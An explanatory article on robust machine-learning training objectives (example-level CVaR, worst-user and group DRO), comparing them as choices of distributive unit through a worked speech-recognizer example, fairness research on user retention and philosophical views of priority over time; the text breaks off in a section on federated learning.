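# Per-example, per-user and per-group robust training objectives as choices of distributive unit

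## How a training objective decides who counts as worst off

A developer chooses a training objective, the measure of error that a training program lowers by adjusting a machine-learning model's parameters. For most models, this is the average error over all the training examples, but a model with a low average can still do consistently badly for the same people. Robust training objectives give extra weight to whatever the model performs worst on. Anyone who writes one has to choose a distributive unit, which means deciding whether the "worst off" can be a single training example, a user with all of that user's examples, or a whole group of users. The objective averages errors within each unit and compares the results across units.

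### Loss, risk and the average

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. For a speech recognizer, it might be the number of words the system got wrong in one spoken request. Risk is a statistical term for the average loss over a stated set of examples, such as all the data, one user's data or one group's data. The true risk is the average over the whole population of possible inputs, and the empirical risk is the average over the examples in hand. A trainer can compute only the empirical risk. Average-loss training, known technically as empirical risk minimization (ERM), means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk over all examples.

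Minimising average loss can fail a minority because the risk over a whole population is a sum of subgroup risks, each weighted by the subgroup's share of the population (Williamson and Menon, 2019, *Fairness risk measures*). If a group supplies 5% of the data and its risk rises by 1, the overall risk rises by 0.05. A fall of 0.06 in the risk of the other 95% lowers the overall risk by 0.057, so average-loss training favours the trade. Collecting more data in the same way does not help much. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a random sample from an imbalanced population will probably be imbalanced too, and a model that fits it may then have a high error rate for the under-represented subgroup.

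The average can still be a reasonable objective. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of optimization under uncertainty, describes the mean as insensitive to high losses as long as low ones offset them, and finds it meaningful when a decision repeats many times and the aim is good average performance. That fits an operator who bears a fixed cost for each misheard word, but not a customer whom the system mishears every morning, because the low losses that offset hers belong to other people.

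### Averaging inside the unit, then comparing units

In Williamson and Menon's framework, robust objectives differ from average-loss training in one place, the rule for combining subgroup risks. A sensitive feature, such as gender, divides the data into subgroups. The objective computes each subgroup's risk, and a rule called an aggregator combines the risks into a single number, which training minimises. If the aggregator is the mean, weighted by each subgroup's share of the data, this is average-loss training. If the aggregator gives more weight to higher risks, a model can achieve a low number only by doing tolerably well for every subgroup.

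Nothing in this depends on gender, or on social categories at all. Atbir and colleagues state the same construction for an arbitrary partition, that is, any way of dividing the data into groups. The general form is then

objective = R(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ), where rᵤ is the average loss over the examples in unit u,

and R is the average, the maximum, or the intermediate rule called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst-off share of the units.

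The partition can be as coarse or as fine as one likes. If a single unit holds all the data, there is only one risk, every rule returns it, and the objective is the average loss. If each example is its own unit, the first step does nothing and the second works on the raw losses. CVaR over these units is example-level CVaR, which needs no information about who produced the examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on protecting groups without group labels in the training data, describes it as the average loss of the fraction α of training points with the highest loss. Williamson and Menon noticed that an existing method, which minimizes the average of the k largest losses in a data set, is equivalent to example-level CVaR, although its inventors had a quite different goal.

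Partitioning the data by person gives worst-user objectives, which average the loss within each user and then minimize the loss of the worst user or the worst share of users. Partitions by social category are usually coarser. Applying the maximum rule to them gives group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest risk among the labelled groups. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) obtains group DRO, conditional value at risk (CVaR) over groups and example-level CVaR from one formula by changing only what counts as a group and how much weight any one group may receive.

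Risk is harder to estimate for smaller units because each has less data. Atbir and colleagues prove a guarantee about performance on new data for units that hold several examples each, but it becomes vacuous when every unit holds only one, so they need a separate result for that case.

Williamson and Menon require an aggregator to satisfy seven axioms, three of which bear directly on distribution. First, the aggregate must exceed the mean whenever subgroup risks differ, so inequality is always penalized. Second, it must depend only on the spread of risks, not on which subgroup has which risk. Third, it must be monotone, meaning that it must not fall when one subgroup's risk rises and the others stay the same. Their definition calls a predictor perfectly fair if all subgroups have equal risk, which includes a model with a risk of 5 for everybody. But a monotone aggregator still gives that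 model a 5, and gives a lower, and therefore better, score to a model with risks of 2 and 2.6. A developer therefore cannot improve the score by making the better-served group worse off to close a gap.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α, a measure from finance, is the average loss of the worst-off share α of the units. For ten users of equal weight and α = 0.2, it is the mean of the two highest user risks. When the share is not a whole number of units, the definition splits a unit. At α = 0.15, the worst user counts in full and the next one at half, so risks of 6 and 3 give (6 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 5. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, round up instead when they estimate CVaR from a sample, which would count both users in full and give 4.5.

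A second definition yields the same number by another route. Each unit has a normal share, πᵤ, which is the weight it carries in the ordinary average. Let an adversary move weight between units so as to make the weighted average of their risks as high as possible, under one limit: no unit's weight may exceed 1/α times its normal share. In symbols,

CVaR at level α = the maximum of Σ qᵤrᵤ, subject to Σ qᵤ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵤ ≤ πᵤ/α.

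With ten equal users and α = 0.2, the normal share is 0.1 and the cap is 0.5. The adversary can do no better than to put half of the weight on each of the two worst users, which returns their mean. (This form also lets example-level CVaR set a ceiling on the risk of groups that nobody has labelled.)

Royset illustrates the equivalence with two decision makers. "Mr. Averse" trusts the proportions in the data but dislikes bad outcomes, so he averages over the worst of them. "Ms. Ambiguous" has no particular dislike of bad outcomes but doubts the proportions, so she takes an ordinary mean under the least favourable mix that the cap allows. They always arrive at the same number, so a trainer can adopt CVaR either out of concern for the worst off or out of doubt that future users will resemble past ones. If someone later established that the proportions in the data were right, only Ms. Ambiguous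 would go back to the ordinary average.

The level α works as a dial. At α = 1 no unit can exceed its normal share, and CVaR is the average. As α shrinks the cap loosens, and once α is no larger than the share of the smallest unit, any unit can carry all the weight and CVaR is simply the maximum. Williamson and Menon connect the two ends with two theories of justice. The average, with all subgroups weighted equally, corresponds to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society as if equally likely to occupy any position in it. The maximum corresponds to the maximin principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which judges by the worst position. (They and Royset use α for the share left out of the tail, so that their 0.8 is 0.2 in the convention used here.)

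In an early experiment, Williamson and Menon varied how strongly the training objective for linear classifiers concentrated on the worse-off subgroup. They used a synthetic data set and the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records, with gender as the sensitive feature. As the objective concentrated more on the worse-off subgroup, overall accuracy fell, and so did the gap between the subgroups in how often the classifier correctly gave a positive answer. They called for more extensive experiments, but the result at least illustrates the trade-off that a model chosen for its worst unit will usually have a higher average loss than one chosen for its average.

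Soma and colleagues give a practical reason not to use the maximum group risk as the objective, even when the worst off are the concern. When another algorithm has generated the groups, a few of them may be outliers on which no model does well. Those few then determine the maximum, and improvements elsewhere leave it unchanged. Capping the group weights shifts some of the weight to ordinary groups. They also describe a family of rules that rank the groups from highest to lowest risk and apply fixed weights that never increase down the ranking. Group DRO and the average of the k worst groups are both special cases.

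### A speech recognizer with ten users

A small invented case shows how much the choice of unit matters. A speech recognizer has ten users, each with two requests. Eight users belong to the linguistic majority and two to a minority. Four of the majority users have one hard request and one ordinary one, and three have two ordinary requests. The eighth, Ana, is hard to understand both times. The minority users make the remaining four requests. The developers can choose between four trained models, A, E, U and G. The first four columns of numbers below give the loss on every request of each kind, with the number of requests in brackets. The last four score each model under a different objective, with the lowest score in bold.

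| Model | Hard, majority (4) | Ana (2) | Ordinary, majority (10) | Minority (4) | Average loss | Example-level CVaR, α = 0.2 | Worst user | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | **2.3** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| U | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 6 | **3.5** | 3 |
| G | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6 | **2.625** |

Average-loss training yields model A, whose losses total 4×4 + 2×5 + 10×0 + 4×5 = 46, an average of 2.3 over the 20 requests. The other models' losses total 50, 52 and 50. Model A has the lowest total because its zero loss on the ten ordinary requests outweighs its loss of 5 on every request from Ana and both minority users.

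Example-level CVaR at α = 0.2 averages the losses on the worst fifth of requests, which is four of the twenty here. Model E's highest loss is 4, shared by ten requests, so it scores 4. Model A has six losses of 5 and scores 5. Model U has four losses of 6 and scores 6. Model G's worst four are Ana's two losses of 6 and two losses of 5, so it scores 5.5. Model E does best because none of its losses exceeds 4.

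The per-user objective first averages risk within each user. Under model U, a user with one hard and one ordinary request has a risk of (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, Ana and the minority users each have 3, and the remaining three users have 1, so the highest user risk is 3.5. Under model E, Ana and the two minority users are worst off, at 4. The same three are worst off under A, at 5, and Ana alone is worst off under G, at 6. Model U ranked last on single examples but ranks first on users because its four requests with a risk of 6 come from four different users, each of whom also has a request with a risk of 1.

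Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst-off group, here either the sixteen majority requests or the four minority requests. Under model G the majority's losses sum to 4×5 + 2×6 + 10×1 = 42, a risk of 42/16 = 2.625, and the minority's risk is 2, so the worst-group risk is 2.625. Under the other models the minority is worse off, with a risk of 5 for A, 4 for E and 3 for U. Group DRO therefore chooses G, the model that treats Ana worst. Her two losses of 6 make up half of the tail that example-level CVaR averages, and they alone determine the worst-user score, but the group score averages them with fourteen other majority requests, most of which have low losses.

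The three different winners depend on the rule as well as the unit. Under the average, with each unit at its normal share, the choice of unit makes no difference, and every partition gives 2.3 for model A. The last three columns use two rules, CVaR for examples and the maximum for users and groups. This doesn't change the winners here, because the maximum over single examples also favours E, and CVaR at α = 0.2 also favours U among users and G among groups. But changing the level can change the winner. At α = 0.6 for users, which counts the six worst of the ten, model E scores (3×4 + 3×2.5) / 6 = 3.25, while model U scores (4×3.5 + 2×3) / 6 ≈ 3.33, so E wins. A developer who cares about the worst-served 60% of users would then choose the same model as one who cares about the worst fifth of requests. "We protect the worst-off user" is therefore an incomplete description of an objective unless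 it also specifies the rule and, for CVaR, the level.

The order of the steps also matters. Löhr and colleagues discuss the reverse procedure, which measures the bad tail within each case and then averages over cases. They note that in medicine, small errors on most patients could then offset large errors on a few. They prefer to take the tail over all outcomes together, because in safety-critical work they want large errors to be rare in the population, whatever their origin. In the speech example, taking each user's worse request and then averaging over the ten users gives models A and E the same score, 3.1, even though A leaves three people with a loss of 5 on everything they ask. The zero losses of the three users with only ordinary requests offset those high losses in the average.

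The normal shares are also a setting, though a less obvious one. Williamson and Menon allow weights that differ from the groups' shares of the data, such as equal weights for groups of unequal size. If each group in the speech example gets half the weight, the plain average of group risks is (2.625 + 2) / 2 ≈ 2.31 for model G, 2.75 for U, 3.06 for E and 3.31 for A. Model G has the lowest average without any worst-case rule, because a minority request now carries four times the weight of a majority one.

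## The case for the single example

The single example requires the least information of the three distributive units, since a trainer needs only the losses and a level α. There is also a moral argument for it. Averaging within a user or a group lets good results offset a disastrous one before users or groups are compared, but a patient who receives a dangerous dose recommendation gains nothing from the next patient's accurate one. With single examples, a high loss is compared at full size.

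A developer who works with single examples also doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter. That decision is hard because the people whom a model serves worst often share a combination of traits. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied considerably across combinations of age and race, and a developer who checked age and race separately could have missed the worst combinations. Li and colleagues still choose a set of attributes, estimate the average loss among people who share them, and take the tail of those averages. If the attributes are detailed enough to describe the whole example, the result is example-level CVaR, the most conservative version of their measure.

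A developer may know which groups to protect but have no record of who belongs to them. Demographic data can be missing, inaccessible or restricted by regulation, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness methods for such cases. One family of methods, which the survey labels Rawlsian, includes a robust training method for data with no demographic records. A company that trains this way doesn't need to ask its users about their race or first language, so it has no such records to leak or misuse.

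### How training finds the worst examples

A program could compute example-level CVaR by sorting all the losses after every change to the model and averaging the worst share. A formula from portfolio optimization, due to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, makes the sorting unnecessary:

CVaR at level α = the minimum over η of η + (1/α)·E[max(loss − η, 0)]

Here E is the average over all examples, and η is a threshold. This is the dual form, which replaces the adversary's maximum over many weights with a minimum over one number.

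Raising η by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of examples with losses above η, divided by α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share α of the examples have losses above η. The best η is the loss at which the worst share α begins, as Li and colleagues state in a lemma. At that η, the second term is the average amount by which the worst examples' losses exceed η, so the total is their average loss.

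For model G in the speech example, at α = 0.2, a threshold of 4 gives 4 + 5×(2×2 + 4×1)/20 = 6. A threshold of 5 gives 5 + 5×(2×1)/20 = 5.5, and a threshold of 6 gives 6. The minimum, 5.5, equals the average of the four worst requests.

During training, the program adjusts the threshold η and the model's parameters together. If an example's loss is below η, max(loss − η, 0) is zero and stays zero when the loss changes slightly, so the example has no influence on the next adjustment. *PERO* (2026), a paper on adapting pretrained models to classify encrypted network traffic, gives the calculation for a small batch of data. The program takes the gradient of each loss, which indicates how the parameters would have to change to raise that loss. It then adds up the gradients for only the examples above the threshold and divides by the number of examples that the tail should contain. The threshold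 moves during training, so an ignored example counts again once its loss exceeds η.

Changes in losses below the threshold therefore don't affect the objective, as long as they stay below it. Under model G the minority's four requests have a loss of 2, and the score would be the same if that loss were 0 or 4.9. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) criticizes CVaR training for discarding every example outside the tail, and credits its own method's high overall accuracy partly to keeping them all. A defender of the single example can reply that leaving these examples out is deliberate, because resources spent on people who already do tolerably well are withheld from those who do not.

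### A ceiling on the risk of unnamed groups

Example-level CVaR at level α is an upper bound on the risk of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data, including groups nobody has thought of.

The proof uses the adversary who moves weight between examples. Suppose the group makes up a share p of the n examples, with p at least α. Give each of the group's pn examples a weight of 1/(pn) and every other example zero. These weights sum to 1, and because p is at least α, none exceeds 1/(αn), the most the adversary may place on one example. This weighting is therefore permitted, and the weighted average loss it produces is the group's risk. CVaR is the maximum weighted average over all permitted weightings, so it cannot be lower than the group's risk. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on automatic revision of the software around AI agents, states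 the same inequality for any distribution of losses, including those with many ties.

The dual form leads to the same ceiling, and its formula gives a valid ceiling at every η, even if training has not found the best one. A group's risk is at most η plus the group's average excess over η. That average excess is at most 1/α times the average excess over all the data, because the group contains at least a share α of the examples and its total excess cannot exceed the total over all the data.

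In the speech example, the minority makes four of the twenty requests, a share of 0.2. Under model E, CVaR at 0.2 gives a ceiling of 4, which equals the minority's risk and is above the majority's risk of 2.125. Under model G, the ceiling is 5.5, while the minority's risk is 2 and the majority's is 2.625, so the guarantee holds but is loose for both groups. The guarantee also covers groups that were not defined in advance. Ana and one user with a hard request make four requests between them, with losses of 6, 6, 5 and 1 under model G, for a risk of 4.5. Ana alone makes a tenth of the requests, and her risk of 6 is above the ceiling. To cover her, the developers would have to lower α to 0.1, where model G's CVaR is 6.

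Although the groups don't have to be named, someone still has to decide how small a group the ceiling should cover. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to choose α. A developer of the warfarin model who wants good performance for patients over 50 of every race can set α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% in their data. Alternatively, the developer can fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which CVaR does not exceed it. If that limit were 3 in the speech example, model E would pass only at α = 0.75, because its fifteen worst requests (ten with a loss of 4 and five with a loss of 1) average 3. The guarantee would then cover only groups that make at least three-quarters of the requests.

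A very small α makes CVaR harder to estimate. The upper bound on a group's true risk depends on CVaR in the whole population, which a developer has to estimate from a sample, and only a fraction α of that sample lies in the tail. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving the size of the smallest protected group can double the data required.

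### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) make an early and detailed case for protecting unnamed groups. They consider services such as speech recognition, where a provider either does not ask for sensitive information or does not know in advance which groups need protection. They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute and appeal to Rawls's difference principle, a form of the maximin rule. Rawls held that an arrangement that favours the worst off is stable as well as fair, because minorities have reason to consent to it and uphold it. Stability matters a great deal for online services, because people who are treated badly can stop using them.

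Their paper acknowledges, without rebutting, the objections that Rawls's principle is extremely risk-averse, that utilitarianism with diminishing returns may be a better alternative, and that the "worst-off group" is an abstraction rather than a demographic group or an individual. The last objection applies with some force to an objective whose worst-off group is whichever examples currently have the highest losses.

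In their model of the feedback loop, a provider retrains repeatedly on data from its current users. The expected size of each group follows the rule

users next round = users this round × ν(group's risk) + new users

where ν is the fraction of users who stay, and falls as risk rises. If a group has a high risk, more of its members leave, it supplies less of the next round's data, and average-loss training gives it less weight.

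The loop can start even when two groups are equal in size and equally well served. In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group of users is at −1, the other is at +1, and a model outputs a single number. Each user's loss is the squared distance from that number. When the groups are equal in size, an output of 0 minimizes the average loss, and every user has a loss of 1. Suppose the group at +1 grows by chance to 55% of users. The best output moves to 0.1, and the losses become 0.81 for the larger group and 1.21 for the smaller. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), about 44% of the larger group stays and 30% of the smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the balanced state is unstable under this rule, even though equal numbers of new users join both groups in every round.

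To break the loop they use a relative of CVaR. Instead of capping the weight of each example, they limit how far the weights as a whole may depart from equality. The limit applies to the chi-square divergence, which for n examples with weights qᵢ is

(1/n)·Σ(n·qᵢ − 1)²

The divergence is zero when all the weights are equal. The robust risk is the highest weighted average loss an adversary can produce with a divergence of at most r. For a smallest group with share α, r is set to (1/α − 1)².

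The proof that this covers the group again shows that all the weight may be put on the group. For a group of share α, that weighting makes (n·qᵢ − 1)² equal to (1/α − 1)² for members and 1 for everyone else. The divergence is the average of these terms, 1/α − 1. If the group is at most half the data, the divergence is no larger than the published radius of (1/α − 1)², so the weighting is allowed and the robust risk is at least the group's risk. The radius can be much larger than needed. For a group with a share of 0.2, the divergence is 4 and the published radius is 16.

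The dual form of this robust risk is the minimum over η of η + C·√E[max(loss − η, 0)²], with C = √(1 + r). (Hashimoto and colleagues print √(1 + 2r), which fits a divergence defined with an extra factor of one half and gives a looser but still valid upper bound.) Examples with losses below η again have no influence. Above η, an example's weight grows with its distance from the threshold, whereas CVaR weights all examples above its threshold equally. Under model G, CVaR at 0.2 puts half the weight on Ana's two requests. The chi-square adversary with a radius of 4 puts two-thirds of the weight on them, for a score of 5.67, and with a radius of 16 it can put all the weight on them, for a score of 6. Model E scores 4 in every case.

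Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square divergence because it is simple to optimize and performed better in their trials than similar divergences. They also prove that if the robust risk stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share falls below the chosen minimum. That level depends on how readily users leave and how many new ones arrive, and they concede that it is hard to check in practice.

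### The simulation and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups, each of which gained 1,000 new users per round. A single straight boundary could classify both groups accurately, but the best boundary for one group was no better than chance for the other. Users left in proportion to the error rate. With average-loss training, random fluctuations eventually upset the balance between the groups, and on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With robust training, it stayed at about 80%. In a separate test with unequal groups, accuracy for the minority was still 75% when it made up 1% of the data. These results confirm the mechanism works when users behave as the equations assume.

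For a more realistic test, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems for tweets. The training corpus contained 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten simple models that predict each word from the one before it, using both average-loss training and robust training on each of five mixtures of the two dialects. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had each worker use one of the systems to retype ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 responses. Each worker rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing.

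The median satisfaction score for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 under average-loss training to 4.0 under robust training, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell slightly. Satisfaction under robust training was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority, and workers' comments suggested that this was because they valued having slang completed more than common words. The training loss was therefore an imperfect measure of what users wanted, and part of the gain may have come from that mismatch.

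Hashimoto and colleagues calculated the retention figures and the growth in minority users rather than observing whether people left a service. They considered a live experiment too expensive, so they treated the yes-or-no answers as the fraction of users who would stay, interpolated between the five mixtures, and put the resulting curves into their model. The workers represented the two groups by copying assigned tweets, whatever dialect they used themselves. The survey is good evidence that robust training produced suggestions people preferred when typing minority-dialect text, but weaker evidence that the method would keep minority users on a real service over several rounds of retraining.

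Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. Those fields have known groups with a history of unfair treatment, and the examples the method protects may not come from those groups. The method's ceiling on a group's risk can also be far above the actual risk, and mislabelled data can fill the high-loss tail. Two of the team, Hashimoto and Namkoong, later worked with John Duchi on a training procedure that controls the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) reports good results on unseen subpopulations in three tasks, including predicting whether offenders would reoffend. That task was a benchmark, though, and the result does not address the objection about whom the method protects.

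### Recent uses

Developers still use example-level CVaR for fairness when they lack demographic labels. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes DAG-FDD, a loss proposed in 2023 that applies the dual formula above to a faked-image detector. For data with demographic labels, its inventors also made a version which compares groups first and then applies CVaR within each group.

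In language-model training, the main reason to focus on single examples has been to avoid rare but serious failures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of adapting a model to human preferences, scores the model's responses with a second model trained on people's choices, and trains the first model to raise the average score. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) objects that good responses can then offset toxic ones. Its method trains on full batches of responses at first and gradually narrows the selection to those with the lowest scores, because a model that sees only failures early in training does not learn what success looks like.

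They tested this on GPT-2, a small model even then, by having it complete film reviews with a positive tone. For the most negative opening passages, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Toxicity after hostile openings also fell in two other data sets. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4, so fluency fell modestly. The tail in this evaluation was the worst openings rather than the worst responses, so it tests the objective indirectly. A test on the larger GPT-J model also favoured the risk-averse version, but it used a single training run.

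Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make α an input to the model, so users can choose a cautious setting for medical questions and a looser one for fiction. A single model trained this way came close to matching separate models trained for each level. Their objective takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. Löhr and colleagues argued against this order of steps, under which good results on some prompts can still offset bad results on others.

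Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, apply CVaR to an even smaller unit, the token (a word or piece of a word). They aim to save computation during pretraining by skipping text that the model already predicts well. For a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, this cut the arithmetic needed to reach a given loss by 22.5%. It did not save time on their hardware, where a smaller model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours instead of 5.3. Their main experiments discard only the easiest 5 to 20% of tokens at each selection step, so training still uses most tokens rather than focusing on the worst off, and they claim no formal guarantee of robustness. This is evidence that tail-based training is feasible for language models, but it has little bearing on fairness.

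Another variation uses the change in loss instead of the loss itself. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) selects among decision rules that a language model writes for computer systems, using the average of the worst 5% of differences from an existing rule. If that average shows an improvement, the new rule is better on average even in the cases where it compares worst. The selected rules cut costs by 12.3% with rare regressions, while a rule written by people cut them by 6.2% with no observed regressions. This measure gives a quite different result in the speech example. Replacing model A with model E raises the loss on all ten ordinary requests by 1, so CVaR of the change at α = 0.2 is +1, and the developers would keep model A. Anyone who promises that no bad outcome will be averaged away therefore has to say whether "bad" means bad in itself or worse than before.

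### When each example is a different person

The argument about users who leave assumes that each user makes one query and so has one loss. Hashimoto and colleagues make this assumption almost in passing, describing the sample in each round as a number of "users (data points)". Under this assumption, the example-level and worst-user objectives are the same, because averaging a single loss changes nothing. A high loss on an example then means that a person was badly served and may leave.

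If the twenty requests in the speech example came from twenty different people, model U would leave four people with a loss of 6 and no better-served request to offset it. Model E, whose highest loss is 4, would be the best choice for both the worst-off example and the worst-off user, and the moral and retention arguments would both support it. But in the original example, all four people have a second, better-served request, which the example-level objective ignores. The autocomplete study also departed from the assumption that each example comes from a different person, since its workers judged a system after ten tweets, while its training objective did not group examples by person.

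## The case for the individual user

Under model U in the speech example, example-level CVaR at α = 0.2 counts only the four requests with a loss of 6. A defender of the individual user objects that a failed request harms the person who made it, since a request has no interests of its own. The strength of that person's claim on the developers depends on everything the system did for them, so an objective should average each user's losses before comparing users.

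The same argument applies to groups, since a speech recognizer's errors on a minority dialect affect its speakers individually. Averaging over one user's requests also has a justification that averaging across a group lacks, because the person who gets a bad response to one request also benefits from the good responses to others.

The objective can be the maximum of the users' average losses or CVaR over users. CVaR over users has the same dual formula as example-level CVaR, with users' average losses in place of single losses. If all users make the same number of requests, CVaR over users can't exceed example-level CVaR at the same α, because the adversary can spread any weight it may place on a user evenly over that user's requests. This bound can be loose: for model U at α = 0.2, example-level CVaR is 6, while the two worst-off users have an average risk of 3.5.

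Ana's case is harder for someone who defends the single example as the distributive unit. Suppose two recognizers produce the same list of twenty losses, including two losses of 6. With the first recognizer, both of these losses fall on Ana, while with the second, one falls on Ana and the other on a neighbour whose other request goes well. Every example-level objective scores the two recognizers equally, whatever the level α, because the score depends only on the list. A worst-user objective can distinguish a system that always fails one person from a system that fails two people once each.

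### Whole lives or single moments

All this assumes that a good result can make up for a bad one when both go to the same person. Philosophers who give priority to the badly off disagree about whether good periods in a life can make up for bad ones in the same way. McKerlie (1997) sets out two answers in *Priority and Time*. On the lifetime view, priority goes to people whose lives as a whole are worse. On the time-specific view, a benefit matters more if the person is badly off when they receive it, however the rest of their life goes.

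The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines two worlds that show the difference between the lifetime and time-specific views. In the first, two people have a wellbeing of 75 throughout their lives. In the second, one person has 100 for the first half of life and 50 for the second half, and the other has the reverse. All four lives have the same average wellbeing, so the two worlds are equally good on the lifetime view. On the time-specific view, the first world is better because nobody in it is ever at 50.

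McKerlie and Larry Temkin used cases in which people are unequal at each moment but equal over their lives to argue that comparing complete lives leaves something out. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) calls Temkin's case decisive and proposes comparing people's best periods with each other, and their worst periods with each other. Huemer's second world contains no inequality on that proposal either. Kappel discusses the same objection in *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997, online 2009). He suggests that the examples are persuasive because of features other than simultaneous inequality, and that they are a reason to stop treating equality as the basic concern.

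McKerlie's time-specific view concerns priority, so the bad moments it compares don't have to coincide. It implies that we should save a medicine for one person's severe pain next year rather than use it for another person's milder pain today. We can treat a training set the same way, counting a loss of 6 in March as much as a loss of 6 in May.

The choice between models E and U depends on this dispute. Suppose Ben is one of the users with a single hard request. Moving from E to U raises the loss on his hard request from 4 to 6 and leaves his ordinary one at 1. It lowers the loss on both of Ana's requests from 4 to 3. Ben's total loss rises by 2 and Ana's falls by 2. If each user's whole record counts, U is better, because Ana's average loss under E is 4 and Ben's is 2.5, which gives her priority. If individual moments count, E is better, because the move to U makes one bad moment much worse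 in exchange for small gains at two moments that were no worse to begin with.

McKerlie also describes a way to combine the views. A benefit could add more value to a life when it comes at a bad time, and priority could then go to the lives with the least value. A trainer could imitate this by squaring each loss before averaging within users. Ben's score under U is then (36 + 1)/2 = 18.5. The worst score under E is 16, for Ana and the minority users, and the worst scores under A and G are 25 and 36. Model E now has the lowest worst score, although the objective still compares users. Anyone who gives bad moments even slightly more than proportional weight has to decide how much more, and here that decision matters as much as the choice of unit.

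Derek Parfit's work on personal identity complicates the lifetime view. Parfit held that a person's survival over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, with no further fact behind them. If distant parts of a life are only weakly connected, there is some reason to treat them as separate recipients. But McKerlie notes that Parfit also described an opposing effect, in which the case for either kind of priority may weaken if the unity of a life matters less, and one might simply weigh benefits by size, as utilitarians do. In training, that would mean returning to the average loss. McKerlie doubts that the case for priority weakens much, since people may value the unity of a life without believing in any further fact.

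Neither effect gives much reason to split Ana's record into single requests, because her connections with herself last Tuesday are about as strong as such connections get. Nils Holtug's version of the priority view also gives little reason to split it, since it counts a person's benefits at other times according to how much self-interest the person has in them now. Matthew Adler keeps the whole lifetime as the unit because he holds that claims to fair treatment belong to persons.

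In the abstract of a talk, Shlomi Segall argues that equality concerns only complete lives, while priority can't apply to anything longer than a time-slice, partly because it works within a life as well as between lives and involves no comparison with other people. CVaR and the maximum don't fit neatly under either principle. They compare users, since they give extra weight to a user for ranking low, but like priority they don't reward a developer for making better-served users worse off. Segall's argument is therefore more of a problem for someone who defends a worst-user objective as pure priority than for someone who cares how users compare.

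### A record of use is not a life

The lifetime view supports averaging over a user's requests only if the user's record is evidence of how well their life goes, and it is usually weak evidence. Ana's record contains two requests to one service. If she is fortunate in everything else, she has low priority under the lifetime view even if the recognizer never understands her. Someone with a hard life whose requests are all understood would come before her. The time-specific view has a similar problem with single requests, since it ranks moments by how well the person's life is going, and a recognizer can mishear someone at a moment when their life is going very well.

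A third view in McKerlie's notes, "priority of needs", fits a service better. It holds that relieving intense suffering is especially valuable, so a painkiller should go to the person in most pain, even if somebody in less pain has the worse life at present. A speech recognizer supplies only the benefit of being understood, so a developer could give priority to whoever is least understood and ignore the rest of their circumstances. The developer would have to argue that being misheard matters in something like the way pain does. The view also doesn't settle whether to measure need over one request or a year of requests.

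A user's record can be misleading even about the service itself. A family may share one device, and one person may have several accounts. People whom the system serves badly may leave, so their records stop early. Averaging a user's results also ignores what the requests were for. Ten correctly transcribed shopping lists don't make up for a failed emergency call, even for the same caller. The case for the individual user is strongest when the requests are similar, the stakes are modest and a failure mainly wastes the user's time and tries their patience.

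### The worst client in federated learning

Most worst-user objectives come from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server sends the current model to a sample of devices, called clients. Each client updates the model on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the updated models. A phone usually belongs to one person, so the data are already divided by user.

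In the standard version, a client's weight is its share of the data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that this share reflects accidents, such as whether a phone was charging and online when the server called. They allow the future mix of clients to be anything, and minimize

the maximum over weights λ of Σ λₖLₖ, where Lₖ is the average loss on client k, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

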